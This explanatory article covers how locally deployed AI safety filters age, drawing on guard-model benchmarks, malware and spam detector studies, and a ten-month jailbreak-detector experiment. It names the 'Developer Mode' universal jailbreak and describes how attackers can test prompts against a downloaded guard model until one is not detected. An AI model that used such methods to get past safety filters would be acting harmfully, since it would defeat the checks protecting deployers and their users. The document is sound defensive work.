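# Keeping locally deployed AI safety filters current against evolving threats

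## What a local safety filter does and why it ages

A safety filter is a separate classifier that checks text going into or out of the main AI model and flags whatever the organisation wants to block. Companies such as Microsoft run these filters on their own servers, so customers of the hosted service get each new version automatically. Hospitals and banks often cannot send patient records or account data to somebody else's server. They can instead download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) and install it on their own machines with a filter beside it. An organisation that runs such a system in its own work is called a deployer. The deployer's filter stays as it was when installed, while attacks, harmful topics and the everyday questions of staff keep changing.

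*Deploy a privacy-focused AI assistant*, a template from the server software company Red Hat, puts four checks around a small Llama model that answers patients' questions: one for Social Security numbers and medical IDs, one for hateful or profane language, one for gibberish, and one for prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a document or web page and meant to redirect a model that reads it. The whole demonstration needs one graphics card and about eight processor cores.

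### How a filter screens prompts and answers

An input filter classifies the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and an output filter classifies the model's answer. According to Meta's model card for its *Llama Guard 4 12B* filter on Hugging Face, input filtering stops harmful content before the main model answers, while output filtering gives the model a chance to answer a bad prompt harmlessly. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also led to more refusals.

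A filter that checks only the prompt can miss a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get an answer the model was trained to refuse. Such a prompt may look innocent until the answer begins. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. The paper's filter computes a probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. Most other filters wait for the complete answer. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a version of each kind, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

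Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard are guard models: safety filters built from a language model. A simple one is Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta retrained to output the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, which of 13 hazard categories the text falls under. Other guard models produce a number. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, put a yes-or-no question about the text to their model and compare its raw scores for the two possible answers:

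s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The filter flags the text when s passes a threshold, here 0.5. A deployer can change the threshold without retraining the filter, but this only trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse.

### Misses, false alarms and rare attacks

The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Neither means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. A fairer way to compare two filters, or one filter at two dates, is to set the threshold so that the filter blocks a fixed share of harmless inputs, such as 1%, and then measure the share of harmful inputs it catches. This measure is called the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate.

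Suppose an organisation's users send 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. At a 1% false alarm rate, the filter blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. If it also catches 90 of the attacks, reviewers find about one real attack in every 12 blocked prompts. If the false alarm rate rises to 2%, the filter blocks 1,998 harmless prompts, and reviewers find about one real attack in every 23. If the miss rate instead doubles from 10% to 20%, ten more attacks get through, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone watching that figure to notice.

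Attacks are much more common in test sets than in this example, so the share of blocked prompts that are harmful will be lower at a bank than in published tests. Even in a public chatbot demo, about 7% of the prompts real people typed were toxic, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* by Artificial Analysis. That comparison, made in partnership with NVIDIA, which publishes guard models, recommends that clinical tools accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. The advice is sensible, though as the arithmetic above shows, it means blocking more harmless prompts.

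### The guard models of 2026

Lenin and colleagues collected F1 scores for most of the open-weight guard models now in use. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that were harmful.

| Guard model | Publisher | Parameters | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 (prompts), 2.0 (answers) | Astroware AI | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 83.6 |
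| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 billion | 88.9 | 82.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | not given | 80.2 |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 7 billion | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Alibaba | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 75.9 | 68.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 27 billion | 70.0 | 65.6 |

IBM's Granite Guardian is missing from this comparison but belongs on the list; IBM included new guardian models in its Granite 4.1 release.

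HaloGuard's place in the table deserves some suspicion because its makers built the second round of training data for its answer filter partly from the filter's errors on the same six benchmarks used to score it. They also reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version and found that 19.4% involved a wrong label in the benchmark and 18.1% a disagreement about policy, so a lead of a point or two means very little.

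The models ranked quite differently in another test. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 models on 79,331 samples. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 16% of the harmful ones, Llama Guard 4 missed 67% and gpt-oss-safeguard 75%. These differences arise partly because the test and the models define harm differently. About 85% of the samples came from a collection that Harsh and colleagues labelled by automatic toxicity score, and they counted profanity as a harm, though Llama Guard 4 has no category for it. The published error counts imply that Qwen3Guard, which ranked first, also blocked about 46% of the harmless samples. The test counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. Had that label counted as safe, the model would have missed 53% of the harmful samples.

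So a deployer cannot learn its filter's miss rate from a public leaderboard. Model size is no guide either, since Harsh and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's parameter count and the share of harm it caught. This helps local sites, which tend to be short of hardware. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), guard models of one to nine billion parameters need a graphics card for usable speed and take on the order of seconds per check on an ordinary processor.

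### Connected, restricted and air-gapped sites

Local filters run in three settings. A connected site runs the filter on its own machines but can reach the vendor's servers over the internet. A restricted network, as the open-source project OKD defines it, has a limited connection to an external network, typically through firewalls and proxies. An air-gapped network has no external connection; Red Hat's *About disconnected environments* describes it as completely isolated, with a physical separation between inside and outside. Vendors also use the word "disconnected", which Red Hat's glossary applies to any site that is isolated to some degree and cannot reach Red Hat's public services.

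A hosted service has three advantages over local filters: automatic updates, a view of attacks on many customers at once, and a supply of recent examples labeled as harmful or harmless. The insurer AXA, for example, adds its own security layer to Azure's hosted filters, and Microsoft describes these layers as regularly updated. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a host can roll out a fix to everybody, while a fix to an open-weight model works only where the people running it install it.

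Connected sites give up less than the others, but the vendor still never sees what their local filters miss. Microsoft, for example, sells local versions of its Azure AI filters as containers (packaged programs that run on the customer's machines), which send it billing data but no customer data. Microsoft generally supports only the current version but lets customers decide when to update, so a site can benefit from what Microsoft learns elsewhere only if somebody installs the new version.

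Customers who host their own copy of the filter from Lakera, a security company, miss improvements when they update late. According to Lakera's release notes, one version from March 2026 included a prompt-injection model retrained on new attack variants, a content filter revised after customer feedback, and fixes for three catalogued security flaws. Lakera offers stable, nightly and version-pinned releases, and a customer who pins an earlier version gets none of these changes until someone changes the pin.

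On a restricted network, staff have to bring in each new version through an approved route, and live services may be unavailable. The small vendor Surfinguard, for example, leaves its community threat feed out of its on-premises product. At an air-gapped site, every new file enters by a controlled physical or one-way transfer. No data goes back to the vendor, so only the site's own staff can label the filter's mistakes. Getting permission to run offline can also take time. Microsoft requires an application for its content-safety containers, which are still in preview, and answers within ten business days.

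Two periods matter in all three settings. The update interval is the time between one installed version and the next. The exposure window runs from a new threat's first use to the day the installed filter can catch it, so it includes the time the vendor takes to notice the threat and retrain the filter, and the time the site takes to install the update. Some new threats can't reach an isolated site, so it has fewer to guard against.

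### Five changes that age a filter

A local safety filter becomes outdated when its inputs or the definition of harm change, even though its parameters stay the same. Either change is usually called drift. The five most important changes are a new form of attack, a new harmful topic, a shift in ordinary use, a new policy, and a new main model.

A new form of attack uses a disguise or role-play that the filter's training data did not contain. Lenin and colleagues attack their own filters every week to find such gaps, which suggests how often they expect new ones. These misses are easy to overlook because the false alarm rate does not change and no user has a reason to complain.

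A filter can miss harmful content on a new topic even when the content isn't disguised. Meta warns that some of Llama Guard 4's categories, including defamation and elections, may require up-to-date facts. The elections category covers false statements about when and where to vote, but a filter whose training ended before the authorities set a polling date has no information for checking claims about that date.

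Ordinary use can change without any attack. A hospital might install an assistant for appointment letters and later open it to the toxicology ward, where nurses ask about overdose thresholds. Lenin and colleagues cite this legitimate question as hard for filters because it shares its vocabulary with harmful ones. The change in use therefore causes more false alarms, and in the example of 100,000 prompts, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate blocks another 999 harmless requests.

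When a policy changes, the correct label for the same text can change too. Calvi and colleagues note that material suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental-health platform, yet most filters label it the same way in both places. Llama Guard 4 has a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which a bank or hospital may want its assistant to give. A mismatch between filter and policy can also leave many violations undetected. One version of Shieldstral, trained only on public datasets, missed 54% of violations when Calvi and colleagues scored it against a separately written list of categories. Some guard models, including NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) and IBM's Granite Guardian, accept the deployer's own policy as text.

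Replacing the main model changes what an output filter has to classify. Lenin and colleagues encountered a related problem when they trained a filter on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, with each answer in a pair coming from a different language model. The filter's success at telling the two answers apart in held-out pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average benchmark F1 improved by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of the gap to the filter learning the two models' writing styles. A filter that relies on style could become less accurate when a deployer installs a main model that writes differently, though they did not test that case.

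Retraining the existing main model carries a different risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that customising a model, even on harmless data, can weaken its refusals. More harmful answers may then reach the filter, and more would get past it even if its miss rate stayed the same.

### A filter that starts at 19%

Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment*, an undated design note for air-gapped sites, describes how one team chose between two versions of Llama Guard 3. The one-billion-parameter version missed 19% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.61% of harmless ones, with a typical delay of 0.02 seconds. The eight-billion-parameter version flagged only 0.2% of harmless prompts, but it missed 38% of harmful ones and typically took 0.07 seconds. Microsoft chose the smaller version. It ruled out its own Azure filter because that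 needed an internet connection, a problem the offline containers now partly solve.

Applied to the 100,000 prompts above, the small model stops 81 attacks, lets 19 through and raises about 609 false alarms. The large one stops 62 attacks and raises about 200 false alarms. The small model therefore stops 19 more attacks but raises about 410 more false alarms, which looks like a good trade for most regulated organisations if the rates hold.

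These rates are rough. For content safety, the team relied mainly on AgentHarm, a set of 416 rows, plus a smaller-profile "golden dataset" for checking misses. The note doesn't state how many harmless prompts the false alarm rates are based on, and AgentHarm alone is too small to measure a rate of 0.2%, since one false alarm in 400 harmless prompts is already 0.25%. The team set aside 662 prompt-injection examples for a later phase, so a site can learn little from the 19% about that kind of attack. Future plans include more languages and possible fine-tuning, but no date for replacing the filter.

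Staleness is the accuracy a filter has lost to drift since its last update. This site has to measure it from the 19% miss rate its filter started with. If the miss rate a year later were 29% at the same false alarm rate, ten percentage points would be staleness. The other 19 would be due to the choice of filter, and a site that attributed them to age would overestimate how much frequent updates can help.

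The comparison also requires inputs of similar difficulty, labelled under the same rules. At the same thresholds, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 6.4% of the harmful answers in one benchmark and 30.1% in another. A deployer who used the first benchmark at installation and the second a year later would see the miss rate rise by about 24 points even if the filter had not aged.

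## Long-run evidence from malware and spam detection

Guard models are only a few years old, so nobody has a long record of how their accuracy changes over time. Researchers do have such records for malware detectors and spam filters. A malware detector is a classifier that judges whether a program is malicious, and it becomes less accurate as attackers change their programs to get past it. Dated collections of Android apps go back to 2010, so researchers can train a detector on one year's apps and test it on the next year's.

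### Why random splits hide ageing

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. If the examples span three years, the training set includes apps from all three years, some of them newer than apps in the test set. Malware also comes in families, groups of closely related programs, and one member in the training set can be enough to identify many others. After a shuffle, most families in the test set also have members in the training set. But new families that were not in any training set keep arriving on real phones.

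A time-ordered test trains a model on examples from before a chosen date and tests it on later ones, month by month. This requires dated examples, which most security datasets lack. The guide *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that data collected at a single moment can't show drift, however researchers split it.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a malware detector's score depends on how it is tested. It tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another. In the time-ordered test, both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The scores below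 are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, DREBIN loses about a third of its score and MaMaDroid more than half. With 90% malware, the mix hides almost all of this decline in both detectors. A program that flags every app would score 0.95 on that mix, slightly above DREBIN's 0.94. The original MaMaDroid paper's best score, 0.99, came from a mix with 86% malware.

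Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless examples must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by an Android function that didn't exist when the malware was written.
- The test set must contain about as much malware as users really meet. For Android apps the available estimates ran from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%.

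A hospital testing a safety filter would have to estimate the share of attacks among its own prompts, which is probably far below 10%.

### The area under time

To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a measure called the area under time, or AUT:

AUT = (1/(N−1)) Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N−1

Here f(k) is the score in month k, usually F1, and N is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. If a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 over four months, the neighbouring averages are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and the AUT is 2.25/3 = 0.75.

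A detector that scored 0.75 in all four months would have the same AUT, but by the fourth month it would be 15 points ahead. AUT is useful for ranking detectors that nobody will update, but choosing an update interval also requires the monthly scores.

Over the 24 test months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months but fell behind later. So the best detector for a site that updates often may not be the best for a site that can't update, and deployers can't tell from a release-day score which detector suits which site.

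Over the two test years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and flagged 965 harmless ones. Pendlebury and colleagues recovered some of the misses without any new data by raising the share of malware in the training set from 10% to 25%. Misses fell to 2,815, but false alarms rose to 2,156. This trade-off is much like that of lowering a guard model's threshold, and the detector learns nothing about new malware from it.

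### How fast malware detectors lose accuracy

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of Android apps and saw its F1 score drop from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. In their seven-year dataset, a detector without updates missed 38% of malicious apps on average.

A single run like this is weak evidence for any exact rate of decay. Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, reran Chen and colleagues' updating method with the original code, settings and data from 2019 to 2021, changing only the random seed, which sets a neural network's starting weights. Across five seeds, the best detector averaged an F1 of 0.79 and the worst 0.69, a gap of 10.6 points, and their miss rates differed by 13.9 points. If a deployer retrains a filter once and it performs ten points better or worse, the difference may be due to chance.

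Duplicate apps also distort measurements of how detectors decay. Alam and colleagues found that about half the training apps had exactly the same features as another app. In July 2020, the first test month, only 6% of the malicious apps were new by this standard. An old detector could do well in such a month, then appear to decay suddenly in a later month with fewer duplicates.

The longest record comes from Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, who assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. The collection includes 1,380 malware families, of which only ten appear in every year up to 2024. Haque and colleagues trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. These are the results for the detector that started best:

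| Apps tested | F1 | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, held out | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector's false alarm rate fell even as the detector became nearly useless. If a hospital's filter aged the same way, staff would have fewer false alarms to complain about each year.

The decline was uneven. Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, were higher from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues attribute the drops to larger changes in the apps. However, they also found relatively few malicious apps from 2017 and 2024, and F1 falls when malware is scarcer, even if the detector works just as well. The miss rate doesn't depend on the proportion of malware, so it is the safer figure to quote.

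Even so, how quickly a detector becomes outdated varies a lot from one dataset to another. When Haque and colleagues trained the same type of detector on a different set of Android apps from 2012, it missed 22% of malware in 2013 and 48% in 2014, but did no worse on average after that, missing 45% from 2015 to 2018.

Windows malware detectors may age more slowly than Android ones. *AsmRAG* (2026) compares three Windows detectors on programs first seen between June 2023 and December 2024. Their F1 scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points between the earliest quarter of these programs and the latest. The paper's own detector, which looks up stored code that does similar things to the code under test, lost the least, while one that relies on surface features of the file lost the most. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 Android apps spanning five years and found less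 drift in Windows programs and PDF files.

Detectors trained on recent data can still become outdated quickly. Some malware uses a formula to generate web addresses for contacting its operators, and a detector has to recognise these addresses from a short string of text. *DRIFT* (2026) tracks three such detectors year by year up to 2025. Versions trained on 2023 data had fairly low error rates at first but degraded rapidly within one or two years.

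### What expert labels buy

Retraining a detector requires new examples, and experts need time to label them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. Active learning is a common way to reduce this work. The detector scores all the new apps, and experts label only those with the least certain scores.

This works well even with few labels. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN with labels for 1% of new apps, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.71. That took 709 labels over two years, or about 30 a month, which is less than half a day's work at the rate above. Labelling all 71,988 apps would take about 37 working days every month and raised the AUT only to 0.82, so labelling 1% gave more than half the improvement of labelling every app.

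Pendlebury and colleagues also tried setting uncertain apps aside without labelling them. DREBIN's AUT reached 0.72, but this left 10,283 apps in quarantine for someone to inspect. The same approach made MaMaDroid slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues improved how a malware detector picks apps for experts to label. Their detector places similar apps close together and compares each new app with its nearest neighbours. If those neighbours include both malware and harmless apps, the new app goes to the experts. With 200 labels a month, the average miss rate was 9%, against 14% for the best earlier method, and the false alarm rate fell from 0.86% to 0.48%. Although it averaged 14%, the earlier method missed over 20% of malware in nine of the test months. The new method recovered faster from such periods, partly because it picked out samples from the malware family causing the most misses.

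Results on newer apps were less encouraging:

| Labels per month | Miss rate, July 2013 to December 2018 | Miss rate, July 2020 to December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 21.5% |

On the 2020 and 2021 apps, increasing the number of labels from 50 to 200 did not improve the detector, which still missed more than a quarter of the malware. Alam and colleagues found that results on this same data varied with the random seed, so even the improvement at 400 labels could partly be luck.

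The experts in these experiments were simulated. Chen and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and treated its current verdicts as correct. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that such verdicts take about a year to settle. A real team labelling this month's apps would therefore make mistakes that the simulated experts didn't, so the estimates of benefit above are probably somewhat too high.

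Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) give the most recent figures on how much labelling detectors need in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. They compared eight ways of choosing what to label and measured the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%. On Windows programs, a detector trained once caught 57% of malware on average. Retraining every month with labels for all new programs raised this to 87%, and labelling only the best-chosen 10% raised it to about 85%. On Android, the detection rate was 75% with a single training and 82% with monthly retraining on full labels, and labelling 10% closed this gap.

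Retraining on a random 1% of the Android apps lowered the detection rate from 75% to 73%, because a batch that small can be unrepresentative and skew the detector. A better method of choosing the 1% raised the rate to 79%.

Minnei and colleagues also tried self-training, in which the detector labels the new examples itself. It needs no experts, which would make it attractive to an isolated site, but it gave worse results than leaving the detector unchanged. On Windows, the detection rate fell from 57% to between 47% and 52%, depending on the settings. The detector's mistakes went back into its own training data. Self-training did help a little when experts first labelled 1% or 2% of the new examples.

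The data on both sides of this comparison have problems. The Windows set combines two collections, from 2017 and 2018, which their makers sampled differently, so part of the 30-point gap isn't due to ageing. For Android, the paper gives training dates up to 2021 and test dates from January 2020. If that isn't a misprint, the two sets overlap in time, and the real loss from never retraining would be larger than 7 points.

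Another way to save money is to retrain only when the data has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports 400 experiments on this approach. Models retrained only after a statistical test detected drift were much more accurate than models that were never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than models retrained on a schedule. This approach would suit a site where each update requires a physical transfer, provided the site can detect drift reliably.

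The evidence on detecting concept drift is mixed. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained simple decision trees on successive periods of Windows malware and checked whether changes in the trees' rules correlated with changes in accuracy. Two-month periods gave the most reliable signal, but only when the trees had to tell one malware family from another, where the average correlation was 0.42. When the trees had to separate malware from harmless programs, which is closer to a safety filter's job, the strongest average correlation had a magnitude of about 0.22 for two-month periods and 0.11 for two-week periods.

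Kalný and colleagues had to collect data for two months before drift became visible, but they did not find that detectors need retraining every two months. They did retrain that often, and accuracy for one malware family, wacatac, still dropped to 60% in the middle of the year. For four other families it stayed around 98%.

### Spam and phishing

Spam filters classify text, so their history should be closer to that of guard models, but the early accounts cover how spammers changed in much more detail than how much accuracy filters lost. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett showed that word frequencies in an archive of spam varied significantly from week to week. Fawcett also complained that researchers had no agreed measure of drift and no long-running dataset for studying it.

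The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) reports that spammers began with simple obfuscation, such as disguising words, then moved to text inside images and to sending from compromised machines. Most earlier evaluations did not try to deal with drift. The review also notes that spam drifts because the products and scams it advertises go in and out of fashion, even when spammers aren't trying to beat filters. A safety filter faces this kind of drift when a new harmful topic appears in plain words.

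The characteristics of Twitter spam accounts had changed enough by 2015 that *Hunting for Spammers* (2015) predicted older detectors would perform significantly worse on newer accounts. Retraining the detectors on new data could make them effective again, even with the same features. A fixed list of spam words was useless beyond the period it came from.

*Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026) tests three detectors of phishing, the use of messages and websites to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The best detector caught 86.3% of phishing in the 2016 data, 83.1% in the 2019 data and 78.4% in the 2021 data. Its detection rate fell by about 8 percentage points in five years, far more slowly than detection rates for Android malware.

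*AURA* (2026) describes a detector for phishing emails and scores it separately on each year from 2015 to 2025. F1 was highest in 2017, at 0.98, and lowest in 2025, at 0.92. The decline also looks like slow ageing, but the test breaks the second TESSERACT rule because the harmless emails come from Enron, which collapsed in 2001, while the phishing emails are up to 24 years newer. Part of the score may therefore reflect the difference between old and new emails. The test also can't measure whether the detector would raise more false alarms on the emails people write today.

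Text-message filters seem to age faster. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) found that traditional models caught a drastically smaller share of spam when tested on newer messages. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, kept a higher detection rate after fine-tuning on a few examples. This is one of the few results here about a classifier built like guard models, and it suggests that such filters can adapt with little data.

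Good time-ordered evidence on text messages is still scarce. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (November 2026) presented results on 43,741 real messages with exact sending times, but lists comparing its models on one time-ordered split as the next step.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference between how spam filters perform in the laboratory and in real use, though it can't show how much of the difference is due to the filters' age. Salman and colleagues sent spam and ordinary messages to phones running three filtering apps, and also tested online services and open-weight models. Published classifiers often catch more than 99% of spam in the laboratory, but every system they tested missed more than 5%, even before they disguised any messages. They then trained their own classifiers on disguised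 spam. This protected well against similar disguises but much less against replacing letters with look-alike characters.

### Where the labels come from

People who receive spam usually recognise it, and many report it. *SpamDam* (2024) collected spam messages that users had complained about on social media. Between January 2018 and September 2023, it found 36,668 on Twitter and 39,909 on the Chinese platform Weibo. Such reports pick up new topics without anyone having to predict them. For example, the researchers needed a separate category for Covid fraud, which no training set from 2015 could have contained.

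Users don't report ordinary messages, so SpamDam had to take its harmless examples from two old datasets, from 2012 and 2015, and these were few compared with the spam. The resulting classifier flagged 71% of harmless texts in a test that consisted largely of ordinary tweets. Adding tweets to the training data as harmless examples cut this to 0.7%, but that figure overstates the improvement because the test also used tweets. On the harmless messages from the two older datasets, false alarms fell from 7.5% to 4.3%. A deployer who retrains a filter only on the attacks it missed could run into the same problem and should include plenty of recent, harmless prompts.

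Phone companies can also check where a message came from, whether its sender is genuine and how many similar messages are going out. An app on the phone that classifies only the text has none of this information. Salman and colleagues deliberately kept it from the apps by sending messages from a new SIM card with no history. A safety filter on an isolated network is in much the same position as these apps.

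User reports also help safety filters less than they help spam filters. Someone who receives spam that the filter missed can report it, but when a safety filter misses a jailbreak, the person who sees the answer is usually the one who wanted it. Prompt injection is a partial exception, because the user is a victim and may notice the assistant behaving strangely.

The site's own staff then have to do the labelling. The malware results suggest that labelling a few dozen well-chosen examples a month could be worth the effort. They don't show that the same number would be enough for prompts, where attacks may be a hundred times rarer than malware was in those experiments.

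### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for the comparison is that attackers in all three fields respond to the filter. *Trident* (2026) describes how malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, read the results and change their code until no scanner detects it. Open-weight guard models make this easier, because an attacker can download the same filter that a bank uses and test thousands of prompts on it without the bank or the vendor noticing. So it is reasonable to expect that a filter nobody updates will miss more attacks over time, and that its false alarm rate will give little warning of this.

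Guard models may not decay at the same speed as malware detectors. Android detectors rely on features such as permissions and function calls, which change whenever the Android system or developers' habits change. A guard model is built on a language model trained on a huge amount of text, so it may well recognise a familiar request in new words. That training should help less with an event or a substance that became known only after it ended. Even among malware detectors tested on the same apps, AUT ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 depending on the features and classifier. Chen and colleagues found a loss of 23 points in six months, while the Windows detectors in *AsmRAG* lost between 1.7 and 4.3 points in about eighteen months. Neither rate would be a sensible default for a guard model, and tests on jailbreaks with known dates are a better guide.

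Labels for AI safety filters also depend on the deployer's policy, which determines, for example, whether an answer about drug doses counts as harmful. Whether an app steals passwords doesn't depend on who installed it, although antivirus programs may disagree about the app for a while. The malware data has no real equivalent of a policy change.

Attackers probably have less incentive to target an isolated site. Malware and spam are profitable because the same trick works on a very large number of phones or inboxes, so attackers have good reason to keep changing it. Few people can reach a hospital's internal assistant, and jailbreaking it earns an outsider nothing. New attacks should therefore arrive more slowly, mostly through staff who have read about them elsewhere or through documents that somebody brings in. But if the hospital uses a popular guard model, attackers with other targets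 have a reason to work on beating it, and their methods will still work on the hospital's old copy when they eventually reach it.

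## A ten-month test of jailbreak detectors

The best time-stamped evidence on AI safety filters comes from jailbreaks that people shared online in 2023. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector, a safety filter that looks only for jailbreaks, on one month of prompts and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It aged much more slowly than most of the Android malware detectors. When they retrained the detector every week on its own labels, its miss rate averaged only 0.3%.

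### Turning votes into daily attacks

Companies that run chatbots rarely share their users' prompts, so Piet and colleagues built a substitute dataset from three public sources covering late February to late December 2023.

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. These were universal jailbreaks, which are reusable prompts with a gap for any harmful request. One of the most popular was an instruction for ChatGPT to act as if it had a "Developer Mode", followed by a space for the user's question.

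The Internet Archive had kept 188 snapshots of the site, which gave vote counts for 76 jailbreaks. Votes measure popularity, so the researchers had to guess how often people used each jailbreak. They drew ten jailbreaks for every day, and each draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user:

- A novice picks jailbreak i with probability v_i / Σv, where v is upvotes minus downvotes.
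- An experienced user picks it with probability g_i / Σg, where g is the number of votes it is gaining per day.

Negative values count as zero. Suppose three jailbreaks have 60, 30 and 10 votes and are gaining 0, 1 and 4 votes a day. A novice picks the third one 10% of the time and an experienced user 80% of the time, so it makes up about 45% of that day's attacks. Each jailbreak enters the simulation on the day its votes peaked, and the researchers ignored any earlier use.

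The other 900 or so jailbreaks come mostly from JailbreakHub, which *Do Anything Now* (2023) first described. The collection contains dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites, but its labels were too unreliable for training a detector. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 prompts and discarded about two thirds, including more than 1,000 role-play stories that could not be used with an arbitrary request. They then inserted a different harmful request into each jailbreak so that the detector could not simply memorise the requests.

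The 19,650 harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers also read 1,200 WildChat prompts that had led to toxic answers and found 54 more jailbreaks among them.

### Nine months without an update

The detector is a three-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. These are the shares of jailbreaks it caught:

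| Detector | Average, 1% false alarms | Average, 0.1% false alarms | Last month, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | not given |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In the earlier example of 100,000 prompts with 100 attacks, a 0.1% false alarm rate would block about 100 harmless prompts. The frozen detector would miss about four attacks on average and five or six by the last month, while a retrained one would usually miss none. Whether that justifies frequent updates depends on how much damage one successful jailbreak can do at the site.

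The benefit of retraining looks real, but its size is uncertain. Piet and colleagues repeated the main comparison ten times with different random seeds and reported an uncertainty of plus or minus two percentage points in the frozen detector's average. They ran the last-month comparison only once. The dataset averages about 390 jailbreaks a month, so a 5.5% miss rate is about 21 prompts. The simulation also repeats popular jailbreaks many times with different requests filled in, so failing to recognise just one or two of them could explain most of the rise in the miss rate. The false alarm rate is even less certain, since 0.1% of a typical month's harmless prompts is about two prompts.

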